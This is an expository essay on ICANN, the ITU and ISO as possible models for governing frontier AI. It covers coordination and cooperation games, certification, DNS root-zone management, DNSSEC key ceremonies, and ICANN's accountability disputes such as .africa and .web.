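# ICANN, the ITU and ISO as precedents for governing frontier AI

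## What coordination bodies do and which problems they can solve

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are international bodies that issue common rules for technologies used across borders. ICANN coordinates Internet names, the ITU coordinates radio frequencies and telecommunications, and ISO coordinates industrial and management standards. Each depends on companies and governments it does not control. Writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) cite all three as precedents for governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

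A few developers build frontier AI, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. A model trained in one country can be used in another within seconds, but the laws that apply to it mostly stop at the border. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) argues that this mismatch calls for a new treaty organisation, and counts telecommunications and industrial standardisation among the fields with lessons for its design. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) looks for similar lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other international regimes. Existing bodies are appealing partly because new arrangements can take years to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, one of the paper's cases, took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. The ITU and ISO had already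 begun work on AI by 2020, but Cihon, Maas and Kemp doubted that it would succeed because many of the organisations involved lacked effective means of enforcement. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) looks to other industries for a more practical reason. It describes firms that cannot tell which of the many AI standards and frameworks to comply with, or whom to hire to check their compliance. Two of its four case studies of how other industries dealt with such confusion are telecommunications and the Internet.

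### The three bodies

ICANN is a nonprofit public-benefit corporation formed in California in 1998 (ICANN, *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers*, 1998). Its central task is managing the root zone, the single list at the top of the domain name system of the servers that answer for .com, .org, .fr and every other top-level domain. ICANN publicly considered a worldwide membership in 1998, but its *Bylaws* (2000) ruled out having members in the legal sense, and the current bylaws still do, according to BTW Media's *ICANN's articles without members*. A board of directors holds the corporate powers, while companies, engineers, civil society and governments develop policy together, an arrangement called multistakeholder governance. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), the "private sector", which includes academics and ordinary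 users, leads this process and governments give advice. The same bylaws disclaim any government-granted regulatory authority but let ICANN make and enforce contracts. Its policies bind the companies that run top-level domains or sell names under them because those companies have signed such contracts.

The ITU began in 1865 as the manager of the first international telegraph networks, according to ITU's *Connecting the world and beyond*, and is now the United Nations' specialised agency for information and communication technologies. Its members include 194 states, over 800 companies and other organisations, and more than 150 academic institutions. Its governance is multilateral, in that only states vote at its governing conferences, with one vote each. The ITU's constitution binds every member state to the Radio Regulations and the International Telecommunication Regulations, and requires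 each state to impose them on the operators it authorises. States revise the Radio Regulations at world conferences, normally every three to four years. The ITU also publishes more than 300 standards a year, which member companies help to adopt and which are voluntary unless national law requires them. The Radio Regulations are a treaty and have legal force whatever the ITU's means of enforcing them, so Völkerrechtsblog's description of the ITU as an organisation that can recommend but cannot compel fits its standards but not these regulations.

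ISO grew out of a conference of 25 national standards bodies in London in October 1946 and came into being in February 1947. It is a non-governmental, not-for-profit association under Swiss law, based in Geneva, and its income comes partly from dues and partly from selling its publications. Only one standards body from each country may join. ISO had 175 members in 2026, some of them without voting rights; each full member has one vote. Technical committees, which any interested full member may join, write the standards. Under ISO's Statutes, these standards are recommendations that members need not follow. They are also voluntary for companies unless a law or contract requires them.

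### Coordination problems and cooperation problems

No world government enforces any of these rules. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, observed that states can still realise common interests through tacit cooperation, negotiation or international regimes, and asked why they succeed in some cases and not in others. Much depends on what each party would gain by breaking the rule. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, represents these gains in payoff tables.

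Two telegraph companies, A and B, operate on either side of a border. Each chooses between code X and code Y. If they choose the same code, messages pass straight through; otherwise, none get across. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B uses code X | B uses code Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses code X** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses code Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

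This is a coordination problem because both companies gain by following the same rule, and once they do, neither gains by being the only one to leave it. If both use X, either would fall from 3 to 0 by switching alone, and the same is true of Y. The table therefore has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where no company can gain by changing only its own choice. At the start, neither company knows which of the two to expect. Suppose A believes that B will use X with probability *p*. Choosing X then brings A 3*p* on average, and choosing Y brings 3(1 − *p*), so X is the better choice when *p* is above one half. A body can solve the problem by publishing "use X", provided each company expects the other to follow it. It needs no inspectors or fines, because a company that ignored the rule would get 0 instead of 3.

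The same property makes a bad standard hard to replace. If code Y improves until its common use would give each company a payoff of 4, both using X is still an equilibrium, because a company that switches alone gets 0. It will switch only if it thinks the chance of the other switching is above three in seven. The payoffs in the table also hold only if neither side profits from cutting the other off. A dominant company sometimes does, because customers who want to reach the most people will leave the smaller network, and the rule is then no longer self-enforcing.

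Now suppose A and B broadcast on neighbouring frequencies and have agreed to limit their transmitters' power. Using more power brings a station more listeners and drowns out the other station.

| | B keeps to the limit | B exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A exceeds the limit** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps to the limit, A gets 3 by keeping to it and 4 by exceeding it. If B exceeds it, A gets 0 by keeping to it and 1 by exceeding it. Either way, A gains one point by breaking the agreement, and the same is true for B. Both therefore turn up the power and end with 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 they would have got by complying. This is a cooperation problem, and the table shows the prisoner's dilemma. Publishing the rule doesn't help, because both broadcasters already knew the limit. Each may have sincerely believed that the other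 would respect it, but a broadcaster that exceeds the limit gets more when the other complies (4) than when it doesn't (1).

Parties need a reason to stay within the limit, which inspections and penalties can provide. Let *d* be the probability that an inspector catches a breach and *F* the penalty that follows. A party no longer gains on average from exceeding the limit once the expected penalty, *d* × *F*, is at least 1, the extra payoff from a breach. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the penalty must be at least 4, which equals the offender's highest possible payoff. The less likely inspectors are to catch a breach, the larger the penalty must be, and inspection doesn't deter breaches if nobody will impose the penalty.

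Repetition can also solve the problem. Suppose the broadcasters face the same choice every month, value next month's payoff at a fraction δ of this month's, and each threatens to exceed the limit permanently after the other's first breach. Compliance is then worth 3/(1 − δ) to each of them, while a breach is worth 4 now and 1 every month after, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as breaching if δ is at least one third, an undemanding condition for two stations that expect to stay in business. But the threat works only if each side notices the other's breach. Radio interference is easy to notice because the victim's own listeners hear it. If a breach leaves no such trace, nobody has a reason to retaliate until the harm is done.

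A body that faces a cooperation problem needs ways to monitor the parties and penalize breaches. Setting up such a body is itself a problem. Aggarwal and Dupont note in *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy* that many people prescribe international institutions where states acting alone fall short, but that this leaves open how states would create them. Inspection costs money and requires states to give up some sovereignty, and each state would prefer that others bear those burdens.

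### One standard, but whose?

Many disputes over standards fit neither table exactly. Everyone wants a common standard, but each party wants it to be its own, because its factories already make the equipment or its companies hold the patents. In the telegraph example, suppose A gets 4 and B gets 2 if both companies use code X, A gets 2 and B gets 4 if both use code Y, and both get nothing if their codes differ. An agreement would still be self-enforcing, since even the company that gave up its preferred code would fall from 2 to 0 by leaving. The difficulty is reaching one. If both companies hold out and neither can predict the other's choice, in equilibrium each insists on its own code two times in three. Their codes then differ in five cases out of nine, and each company gets 4/3 on average, less than the 2 it would get by settling on the other's code.

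When two sides prefer different standards but would both rather agree than not, even the likely loser has a reason to accept a procedure for choosing, such as a vote or an expert committee. Both sides also have a reason to fight over the procedure, and the side that would lose less without an agreement has the advantage. Political scientists have applied this reasoning to telecommunications, where countries often disagreed over whose terms to adopt and worried less about cheating. Sometimes no procedure produces an agreement. European governments tried in the 1960s to settle on one system for colour television but failed, and some countries adopted the French SECAM while others adopted the West German PAL.

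Governments can be in the same position over laws. Faveri and colleagues distinguish technical interoperability, the connection of different systems, from regulatory interoperability, the deliberate overlap and consistency between different countries' rules. A company that sells in ten countries gains from consistent rules. Each of the ten governments may agree that consistency helps but still prefer that the other nine adopt its own rules.

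The same organisation, after the same kind of vote, can issue one "standard" for the width of a plug and another that limits what a factory may release into a river. ISO's catalogue has room for both kinds, because its Statutes list easier international trade and the spread of good social and environmental practice among its aims. A manufacturer who ignores the plug standard is left with plugs that do not fit, but one who ignores the pollution limit saves money and harms people downstream, so somebody has to check that manufacturers comply with the limit.

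### How a standard gets checked

For example, the buyer of a bicycle helmet cannot test it without destroying it, and a maker who thins the foam saves money on every unit. A standard prescribes a test in which technicians put a dummy head inside the helmet, drop it onto an anvil from a set height, and measure how much of the shock reaches the head.

Conformity assessment is any procedure that checks whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard. A helmet maker, for example, can run a drop test in its own laboratory and declare the result. A large retailer can test samples before it places an order. The term "certification" applies only when the maker goes to an independent body, which tests samples, may inspect the factory, and then issues a written statement that the helmet meets the requirements.

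A certificate is only as reliable as the certifier is competent and honest, and the cyclist can judge neither. The certifier usually also has a conflict of interest, because the maker pays its fee and could take the business elsewhere. Certifiers and laboratories are therefore checked by an accreditation body, an authorised organisation that is often national. Its assessors look at whether the instruments are accurate and the staff qualified, watch tests in progress, and can suspend a certifier that falls short. ISO publishes standards for helmets and for how certifiers and accreditation bodies should work, but it does not issue certificates or accredit certifiers.

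In the terms of the broadcasters' table, this chain raises *d*, the chance that somebody catches a breach, but by itself does little to raise *F*, the penalty. Losing a certificate hurts a helmet maker if the law forbids the sale of helmets that fail the standard, or if shops and insurers insist on the certificate. Otherwise, the maker loses only the use of a logo. The penalty has to come from a legislature, a court or a customer, unless the rule-making body has a control point, meaning a resource or service that participants need and that it can withhold from those who break the rules. For a company that runs a top-level domain, its entry in the root zone is such a resource.

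## ICANN: how one list of Internet names is kept

The root zone is a text file that lists the servers for some 1,400 top-level domains, such as .com. When someone types www.example.com into a browser, the computer needs a numerical address for that name. It sends a query to a resolver, a server that looks up names for others and usually belongs to the user's Internet provider or to a company such as Google. If the resolver has no relevant answers stored, it sends the query to one of the root servers, which twelve organisations run. The root server returns the lines of the root zone that list the servers for .com. The resolver then queries one of those, gets back a list of the servers for example.com, and gets the address from one of them. It stores the answers, keeping the .com entry for up to two days, so most lookups never reach the root.

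Anyone can copy the root zone, add a line and set a resolver to use the copy. If a second root assigned .shop to a different company from the first, the two companies could sell the name flowers.shop to different florists. Customers would reach one florist or the other depending on which root their provider's resolver used, with no error message. If a tenth of users were on the second root, a link to flowers.shop sent between two people chosen at random would open the wrong shop 18% of the time. For senders on the second root the figure would be 90%, so they would have the stronger reason to switch back. A similar conflict arose in 2001, when ICANN added .biz to the root although a small alternative root had already sold names under its own .biz. Hardly any resolvers used the alternative root, so almost everyone reached ICANN's .biz. Like the two telegraph companies, resolver operators each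 lose by using a different list from everyone else.

### How a change reaches the root

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) handles requests to change the root zone. It is a set of functions rather than a separate organisation, and an ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) carries them out. If the manager of .fr wants to replace one of its servers, the request goes through the steps in IANA's *Root Zone Change Request Process* (2013):

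1. The manager submits the request online, and staff check that it is complete and clear.
2. IANA tests the technical details and sends any faults back to the manager to fix.
3. The contact persons for .fr confirm that they agree to the change.
4. Staff check the request against any special obligations and regulatory requirements.
5. If the request would in substance hand .fr to a new manager, IANA assesses it under separate criteria.
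6. IANA repeats the technical tests, in case something has broken in the meantime.
7. The change goes into the root zone and into a public database of who runs each domain.

IANA approves the change, and Verisign, the American company that also runs .com, edits the file. IANA sends change requests to Verisign, which maintains the underlying database, as David Conrad explained in a message that John (2024) quoted on a network operators' mailing list. Verisign then builds the root zone and distributes it to the root server operators. John replied that ICANN, IANA and Verisign have no authority to remove any of those operators.

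IANA has a time limit or accuracy target for most of these steps and reports on them every month. In December 2025, it met 60 of 64 targets (IANA, 2025). It had 72 hours to get routine technical changes into the root zone, and 99% of them took 24.4 hours or less. A bug that stalled outgoing email caused all four failures. Notices that should have left within a minute took over 16 hours in one category and over 61 in another, and staff sent them by hand until they could fix the software. Verisign reports separately on its part of the work. Its contract gives it 72 hours to publish at least 99% of standard changes and six hours to publish every emergency change. According to its *Root Zone Maintainer's Monthly Service Level Report* (2026), Verisign met all its targets in May 2026.

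A Customer Standing Committee (CSC), whose voting members come mainly from the companies and organisations that run top-level domains, reviews IANA's results each month. Its members have good reason to pay attention, because a mistake in the root could take their own domains offline. The CSC (2026) judged IANA's work for May 2026 satisfactory. IANA had met 98.4% of its targets, and the one failure was a repeat technical check that took 12.69 minutes instead of 10. ICANN's board must also convene a broader review at least every five years, according to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*. The monthly figures measure speed and accuracy, so they would not show whether IANA had given a disputed domain to the wrong applicant.

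### The chain of contracts

ICANN signs a registry agreement with each company that runs a generic top-level domain, such as .com or .shop. It signs a separate accreditation agreement with each registrar, a retailer such as GoDaddy that sells names under those domains. Registries must deal only with accredited registrars, so a registrar that loses its accreditation loses access to the generic domains. The registrar has a contract with each customer, and the accreditation agreement prescribes some of that contract's terms. Country-code domains such as .fr and .de are mostly outside this system of contracts. Their managers have looser arrangements with ICANN, or none, and answer mainly to national law and their local communities.

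Registries and registrars agree in their contracts to follow "consensus policies" that ICANN may adopt later on a limited list of topics, so ICANN doesn't have to renegotiate hundreds of contracts for each new rule. A working group drafts the policy, and a council representing registries, registrars, businesses and non-commercial users votes on it. If a supermajority of the council approves, the board must adopt the policy unless more than two-thirds of the directors find that it is not in the interests of ICANN or its community. An adopted policy binds every registry and registrar it covers, including any that opposed it.

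The Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy, which ICANN adopted in 1999, binds people who have never dealt with ICANN, because they agree to it in the registrar's terms of sale when they register a domain name. If someone registers a bank's trademark as a domain name, the bank can take the case to a panel. It must show that the name is confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. If the bank wins, the registrar must transfer or cancel the name unless the holder goes to court within ten business days.

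The contracts also fund ICANN. A registrar pays $4,000 a year for its accreditation and about 20 cents for each year of registration it sells. A registry pays a fixed annual fee and, above a certain volume, about 25 cents per transaction. Customers cover these charges in the price they pay for a name. ICANN therefore needs no government grants, but most of its income comes from the companies it oversees.

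### How a registrar loses its accreditation

Most enforcement starts with an outside complaint. Current holders of names accounted for 27% of compliance cases in 2025, while ICANN's own compliance staff accounted for 14%. If a complaint appears to fall under the contract, staff normally send the registrar up to three inquiries, with a faster route for urgent cases. ICANN next issues a formal notice of breach, which usually gives the registrar 21 days to fix the problem. After that, ICANN can suspend or terminate the registrar's accreditation, though the registrar can contest the decision. The table shows how many complaints about registrars ICANN took to each stage in 2025. "DNS abuse" here covers phishing, malware and other harmful uses of domain names.

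| Stage | All complaints | DNS abuse and other abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 17,884 | 10,206 |
| Closed before any inquiry | 12,933 | 7,351 |
| First inquiry | 2,043 | 541 |
| Second inquiry | 249 | 79 |
| Third inquiry | 65 | 20 |
| Escalated notice | 84 | 14 |
| Notice of breach | 10 | 2 |
| Suspension | 0 | 0 |
| Termination | 8 | 0 |

Abuse made up more than half of the complaints but led to no terminations. ICANN cited unpaid fees in seven of the ten breach notices and six of the eight terminations. It can easily prove that an invoice is unpaid, but it has to judge whether a registrar's response to a phishing report was prompt and appropriate. Registrars have had a specific contractual duty to act against DNS abuse since April 2024. By early December 2025, ICANN had opened 463 investigations under the new requirements and issued four breach notices (ICANN, 2026). The totals don't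 show whether there were so few notices because many registrars fixed the problem when ICANN first wrote to them, which would be a good sign, or because ICANN was lenient.

ICANN took formal action more often in 2026. In the first half of the year, 19 complaints reached the breach stage and 17 reached termination, though several of these may concern the same registrar. ICANN sent no formal notices to registries in the twelve months to June.

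ICANN ended the accreditation of Fewmoretaps OU, an Estonian registrar trading as Trustname.com, with effect from 11 September 2026. It had sent the company four breach notices between June and August. According to CADE Project's *ICANN terminates two registrars over compliance and DNS abuse failures* (2026), ICANN found that the company had repeatedly failed to deal properly with reports of abuse, including phishing sites that impersonated financial institutions.

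Names stay registered even if the registrar that sold them loses its accreditation. Registrars must regularly deposit a copy of their customer records with an independent escrow agent, so that ICANN can move the names to another registrar. Without those copies, ICANN would have to either tolerate a bad registrar or strand its customers. This helps to explain why ICANN enforces a requirement that might look like paperwork. Missing escrow arrangements were among its main concerns when it threatened to terminate the accreditation of Netdorm, an American registrar accredited for more than 20 years, according to *Decades-old US registrar gets a spanking* (Murphy, 2025).

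### Signing the root

Even if the root zone is accurate, an attacker can forge an answer on its way to the resolver. The Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) let resolvers detect such forgeries by checking digital signatures. A resolver checks the signature on an answer from example.com with a key whose fingerprint appears in .com, and checks .com with a key whose fingerprint appears in the root zone. No higher zone holds a fingerprint of the root's own key, so the resolver must already have a copy of the root's public key, known as the trust anchor.

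Anyone who stole the private root key signing key (KSK) could sign false answers for any name on the Internet, so ICANN keeps it offline and seldom uses it. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* describes a gathering, usually held four times a year, at which participants use the KSK to sign the working keys for a three-month period. Verisign uses those working keys to sign the root zone.

The ceremonies alternate between two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site keeps copies of the KSK in tamper-resistant devices. Each also has seven crypto officers, volunteers from the Internet community who work for neither ICANN nor Verisign. Every officer holds the physical key to a deposit box containing a smart card, and a device will sign only after at least three of the seven cards have unlocked it. One ICANN employee leads the ceremony from a printed script. Two others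 each control a safe, one holding the devices and the other the cards. An internal witness records the time of each step and any departure from the script. Before the signing, a Verisign representative confirms that the file's fingerprint matches the one Verisign sent. Seven more volunteers hold cards for recovering the KSK from an encrypted backup if the devices at both sites fail, and at least five of them would have to take part.

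ICANN films and streams the ceremonies and publishes the recordings, annotated scripts and logs. Each year an outside accounting firm examines whether the controls on security, availability and processing worked as ICANN had described them, and ICANN publishes the firm's report. Anyone can use the public key to check the signatures made at the ceremonies, without trusting ICANN or its auditor.

ICANN can relax the procedure in an emergency. In April 2020, when the pandemic prevented travel, crypto officers sent their box keys to ICANN staff in tamper-evident bags and watched remotely. The staff signed nine months of working keys instead of three, to put off the next ceremony. On that one occasion, the officers' independence depended on sealed bags and a video link, but outsiders could see this from the published record.

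### The key changes of 2018 and 2026

Replacing the KSK is harder than using it, because every resolver that checks signatures needs the new key before the root switches over. Most can learn it automatically. Once the new key appears in the root zone, signed with the old key, the resolver monitors it for at least 30 days before trusting it. To plant a false key, an attacker would have to keep control of the infrastructure for that whole period (Hackaday, *This Week In Security*, 2026).

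ICANN planned the first change for October 2017 but postponed it by a year after data from resolvers suggested that some did not have the new key. The delay gave engineers at Verisign and ICANN time to contact software developers who had neglected to include the new key, according to their CircleID article, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. The change went ahead in October 2018 with few disruptions. ICANN had heard of only two Internet providers with outages around that time, but APNIC Labs, a research group that measures Internet use, thought the claim of little harm should be investigated further with other data.

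For the second change, IANA generated a key in 2023 but abandoned it after the maker of its signing devices stopped producing them. It created a replacement in April 2024 and published it in the root zone on 11 January 2025. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report which keys they trust had adopted it, according to ICANN. The new key began signing on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs .jp. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

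One affected system was an ASUS home router. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, found that the router's latest official software, released six weeks before the change, still contained only the old key, so the router rejected valid answers. Reddit's main page loaded but its images did not, while Google's and Cloudflare's resolvers found all the same names. Niiranen was one person testing one router, but he could reproduce the fault, and volunteers who maintain an alternative version of the ASUS software had added the new key in February. ICANN had given ample notice but has no contract with router makers.

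### Who uses the signatures

More than 90% of top-level domains have signatures, partly because ICANN's registry agreement requires them for generic domains. Only around one .com name in twenty has them. Signatures protect only users whose resolvers check them, which in early 2025 was roughly a third of users worldwide. The share was about 85% in Estonia, Sweden and New Zealand, 60% in India, 10% in Portugal and 9% in Romania. Some network operators had turned checking off after using it for a time.

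The ASUS fault suggests one reason for this. The router cut its owner off from legitimate sites on 12 October because it checked signatures, and it would have worked normally if it had not. An operator that adopts DNSSEC takes on extra work and the risk of such errors to protect its customers against a forgery they may never encounter. Well-run ceremonies make the root key more trustworthy, but they do not change this trade-off for the operator.

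### Why operators keep to the list

ICANN runs a list that nearly everyone uses, but it also supports a security system that many operators ignore. A provider that sets up its own root cuts its customers off from other people, and they complain within hours. Operators can ignore the security system's signatures more easily because their customers can still reach every website. Operators already saw that a common list was useful, so ICANN only had to keep it accurate enough that nobody had cause to start another.

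Control of the root list lets ICANN enforce its contracts with registries and registrars without police powers. This power weakens with distance from the root. It is strong over a registrar that has not paid its fees, weaker over one that is slow to deal with phishing, and absent over a company that makes routers. Sceptics of an ICANN for AI start from the objection that AI has no equivalent of the root.

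ICANN also asks little of those who depend on it. Its bylaws forbid it to regulate the content that Internet services carry, and in the year to June 2026 its compliance staff closed about four complaints about registrars as out of scope for every five they received. In late February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine asked ICANN to have Russia's top-level domains revoked. ICANN refused, saying that its role was to keep the Internet working and that it did not take punitive action. If it had agreed, other governments would have had to consider whether their own domains might be next, and they would have had more reason to set up their own root.

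## ICANN: who can overrule it

The United States government formally oversaw ICANN from the start. In the late 1990s, an agency of the US Department of Commerce proposed privatising the management of Internet names, and in 1998 ICANN signed a contract with the department. The two agreed in 2016 to end the government's supervision, according to the California Court of Appeal's *DotConnectAfrica Trust v. Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2021). ICANN had been free of that oversight for about six years when it refused to cut off Russia's domains in 2022.

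The department had issued a White Paper on the change, and supporters debated the idea at meetings in Reston, Geneva and Singapore. Tamar Frankel, the law professor who chaired the first meeting, split participants into small mixed groups and let each group report only what its members agreed on. One organiser recalled in CircleID that participants still doubted they could manage without a government to make the final decisions.

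Governments advise ICANN's board, outside arbitrators can review its decisions, and since 2016 ICANN's community groups have been able to jointly block some of those decisions through a body called the Empowered Community. Most of the disputes that have tested government advice and outside review arose from a programme that ICANN opened in 2012, which added about 1,200 top-level domains.

### Advice from governments

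The Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) has more than 150 members, including states and organisations such as the African Union Commission. It advises ICANN's board when ICANN's policies may affect public policy or conflict with national laws or international agreements. The board must consider this advice but need not follow it.

In ICANN's 2012 programme for new top-level domains, consensus advice from the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) against an application created a "strong presumption" that the board should reject it. If only some governments objected, the committee could pass on their concerns for the board to discuss with them. A government therefore had much to gain from getting the rest of the committee to join its objection, and the others had little reason to question it. Heather Dryden, then the committee's chair, testified that governments do not evaluate one another's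 concerns, according to the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2015).

### How a review works

The Independent Review Process is ICANN's last internal appeal. It is open to anyone whom a board decision has materially harmed, and usually goes as follows:

1. The claimant may first ask ICANN to reconsider. A committee of ICANN's own directors handles the request.
2. The claimant can then enter a "cooperative engagement process", which ICANN (2022) describes as a voluntary attempt to resolve the dispute or narrow it.
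3. If that fails, the claimant files a case with the International Centre for Dispute Resolution, the international division of the American Arbitration Association.
4. Three arbitrators form a panel. In the .africa case, each side chose one and the centre chose the third.
5. The two sides exchange written arguments and evidence, and the panel may hold a hearing.
6. The panel compares the board's conduct with ICANN's articles of incorporation and bylaws, and declares whether the board complied with them.
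7. The board considers the ruling and decides what to do about it.

In the sixth step, the panel decides whether the board followed its own rules, not whether it made the right choice. A board that breaks its rules while rejecting a hopeless application can lose the review and then properly reject the same application again.

The seventh step raises the question of whether ICANN has to obey the panel. In the .africa case, ICANN argued that a panel could only state an opinion and recommend a temporary halt while the board considered it. The panel disagreed, because ICANN had chosen arbitration rules under which decisions normally bind both sides and had made applicants give up their right to go to court. The panel wrote that if the process were only advisory, ICANN should at least tell people before they spent money on it. One purpose of the review under ICANN's bylaws is now to secure "binding,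 final resolutions" that courts can enforce, according to ICANN's *Cooperative Engagement and Independent Review Processes Status Update* (2023).

### The contest for .africa

Sophia Bekele, an Ethiopian-born entrepreneur, founded DotConnectAfrica Trust (DotConnect) to run the .africa domain. ICANN required anyone applying for a region's name to have the support of 60% of the region's governments. The African Union Commission, the secretariat of the African Union, endorsed DotConnect in 2009 but withdrew its support in April 2010 and invited proposals from others. DotConnect refused to take part because it believed the Commission had already decided the outcome. ZA Central Registry, a South African non-profit, was the only bidder and won the Commission's support. Both organisations applied to ICANN in 2012.

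In April 2013, the GAC advised by consensus, without giving reasons, that DotConnect's application should not proceed. The board accepted the advice in June and rejected a request for reconsideration in August. DotConnect began an independent review that October. While the case was pending, ICANN signed a contract with ZA Central Registry. According to DotConnect, it had asked ICANN the day before to wait. The review panel then ordered ICANN to stop processing all applications for .africa.

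When the panel pressed Dryden on what rules the committee had followed, she replied, "No rationale with the consensus objections." In July 2015, the panel ruled that the board should at least have investigated before rejecting DotConnect, and that the board's conduct had been inconsistent with ICANN's articles and bylaws. It recommended that ICANN resume evaluating DotConnect's application. It did not grant DotConnect the 18 months it wanted to gather support from governments, and it made no finding on DotConnect's accusations of favouritism and conflicts of interest.

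The board accepted the ruling a week later and paid DotConnect about $198,000 in costs. The noncommercial users' group within ICANN thought the board had little choice, because it faced growing pressure to accept accountability reforms (NCUC 2015).

DotConnect failed again when ICANN resumed the evaluation. It insisted that its old letters of support were enough and refused to supply new ones, although the Commission had told ICANN that it backed only the rival bid. Apparently all 55 African states also backed only that bid. DotConnect could have sought a second independent review under ICANN's rules, as applicants for .hotels and .radio had done, but in January 2016 it sued ICANN in Los Angeles instead.

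The courts never ruled on the merits of DotConnect's case. DotConnect had told the arbitrators that its waiver barred it from suing, so it deserved a fuller hearing than ICANN wanted to allow. The panel had agreed, and DotConnect had gained seven procedural advantages, including live witnesses and access to ICANN's documents. In 2019 the trial judge ruled that DotConnect could not take the opposite position in court, under a rule called judicial estoppel. The California Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in 2021. DotConnect's side objected in CircleID (2021) that estoppel applies only to a party that succeeded with its earlier position and benefited from it, and that DotConnect had not. That objection is hard to reconcile with the seven advantages. But estoppel meant that nobody tested DotConnect's more serious accusations at a trial.

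### What a win is worth

In the dispute over .persiangulf, the GAC told the board that it did not object to the application. Arab states on the Gulf prefer the name "Arabian Gulf", and some had voiced concerns inside the committee. The board let the application go ahead. The Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of Arab states, asked for a review and won in October 2016. The review panel called the board's decision-making "virtually non-existent" and recommended that ICANN take no further action on the application.

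In March 2018, 17 months after the ruling, ICANN's board agreed to repay the council's costs of about $108,000 but disputed several of the panel's findings, according to ICANN's *Further Consideration of the Gulf Cooperation Council Independent Review Process Final Declarations* (2018). The board also decided to talk to the governments concerned and look at the application again. The trade news site Domain Incite reported that ICANN later rejected the application, as the council had wanted.

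A third panel found that the board, in handling .amazon, had failed to determine independently whether valid public-policy reasons lay behind the GAC's advice. Domaining Africa's *GCC vs ICANN IRP faults the ICANN Board's Barebones Resolution* quotes the passage. The .africa and .amazon panels both faulted the board for deferring to governments whose advice it was free to question.

Companies have also used the process against each other. In 2016, Nu Dot Co won the rights to .web at auction for $135 million, with money secretly supplied by Verisign, the operator of .com. The runner-up, Afilias, complained to ICANN and later sought a review. In 2021 a panel unanimously found that ICANN had not handled the complaints fairly and transparently, according to Afilias (2021). But the panel refused to disqualify the winning bid, and according to ICANNWiki, ICANN won on most of the remedies Afilias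 had requested.

The dispute continued until 2026, when the parties settled on confidential terms and .web entered the root zone under Verisign's control. Domain Incite's *web could be a huge payday for Verisign* inferred that Verisign had paid its opponent to withdraw. If so, the runner-up received money from a competitor rather than from ICANN.

Until 2019, ICANN's contracts limited annual price increases for .org and .info to 10%. ICANN dropped the limits when it renewed the contracts. This led Ethos Capital to try to buy Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs .org, but the sale failed in 2020. Namecheap, a large registrar, sought a review of the decision to drop the limits. In December 2022, a panel found that ICANN's board had shirked its duty to make the decision itself and had not been transparent enough. The panel recommended that ICANN commission an economic study, consider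 whether to restore the limits and, if so, approach the registries.

Namecheap sued in Los Angeles in early 2024, complaining that ICANN had done little. ICANN argued that it had no obligation to follow a panel's "recommendations". In February 2025, the court upheld the panel's findings, but by then ICANN had obtained its study and resolved not to restore the caps. Namecheap asked the court to make ICANN negotiate with the registries anyway. The court refused that July, finding that ICANN had considered the recommendations and there was nothing left to enforce. Namecheap had already started a second review, which it dropped in November (Murphy, 2026, *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps*). The price of .info had risen by 75% since 2019, from $10.84 to $19. Public Interest Registry had not raised the price of .org.

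ICANN has lost a fair number of reviews, which suggests that the arbitrators are independent of it. When it loses, the board usually has to pay costs and repeat the decision with more care. This helps claimants who lost because nobody read their file, but is much less useful to those who need a different decision, because the board that broke the rules generally makes the new decision too.

### Twelve arbitrators

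ICANN was also slow to form the standing panel that its bylaws required, a permanent pool of trained arbitrators who could hear cases faster and more cheaply. In June 2014, the .africa panel complained that more than a year had passed without ICANN forming one or explaining the delay. ICANN's board did not approve the members until January 2024, and published their names that September.

The pool has 12 members, mostly lawyers and law professors. One is African and the others are European or North American. Domain Incite also noted that Jones Day, the law firm that defends ICANN in the reviews, was to write the legal language of their revised rules. These facts give a losing claimant from Cairo or Manama grounds for suspicion, but they don't show that a panel has been unfair, and panels without a permanent pool had often ruled against ICANN.

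### The Empowered Community

The reviews let an injured party complain after a decision. The Empowered Community gives ICANN's community groups powers over ICANN's budget, its bylaws and the removal of directors. ICANN needs the Empowered Community's approval to change its most important bylaws, known as fundamental bylaws.

In 2024, the groups stopped such a change without holding a vote. ICANN was setting up a $220 million grant programme funded by auctions of top-level domains. Everyone broadly agreed that unsuccessful applicants should not be able to start reviews, since legal fees would reduce the money available for grants. But the board proposed a wider amendment, which would have made it easier to rule out reviews for other programmes later. The committee representing ordinary users supported it, but every other community group objected. In May, board member Becky Burr conceded that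 it was "not going to pass the Empowered Community". The board replaced it with an amendment limited to the grant programme.

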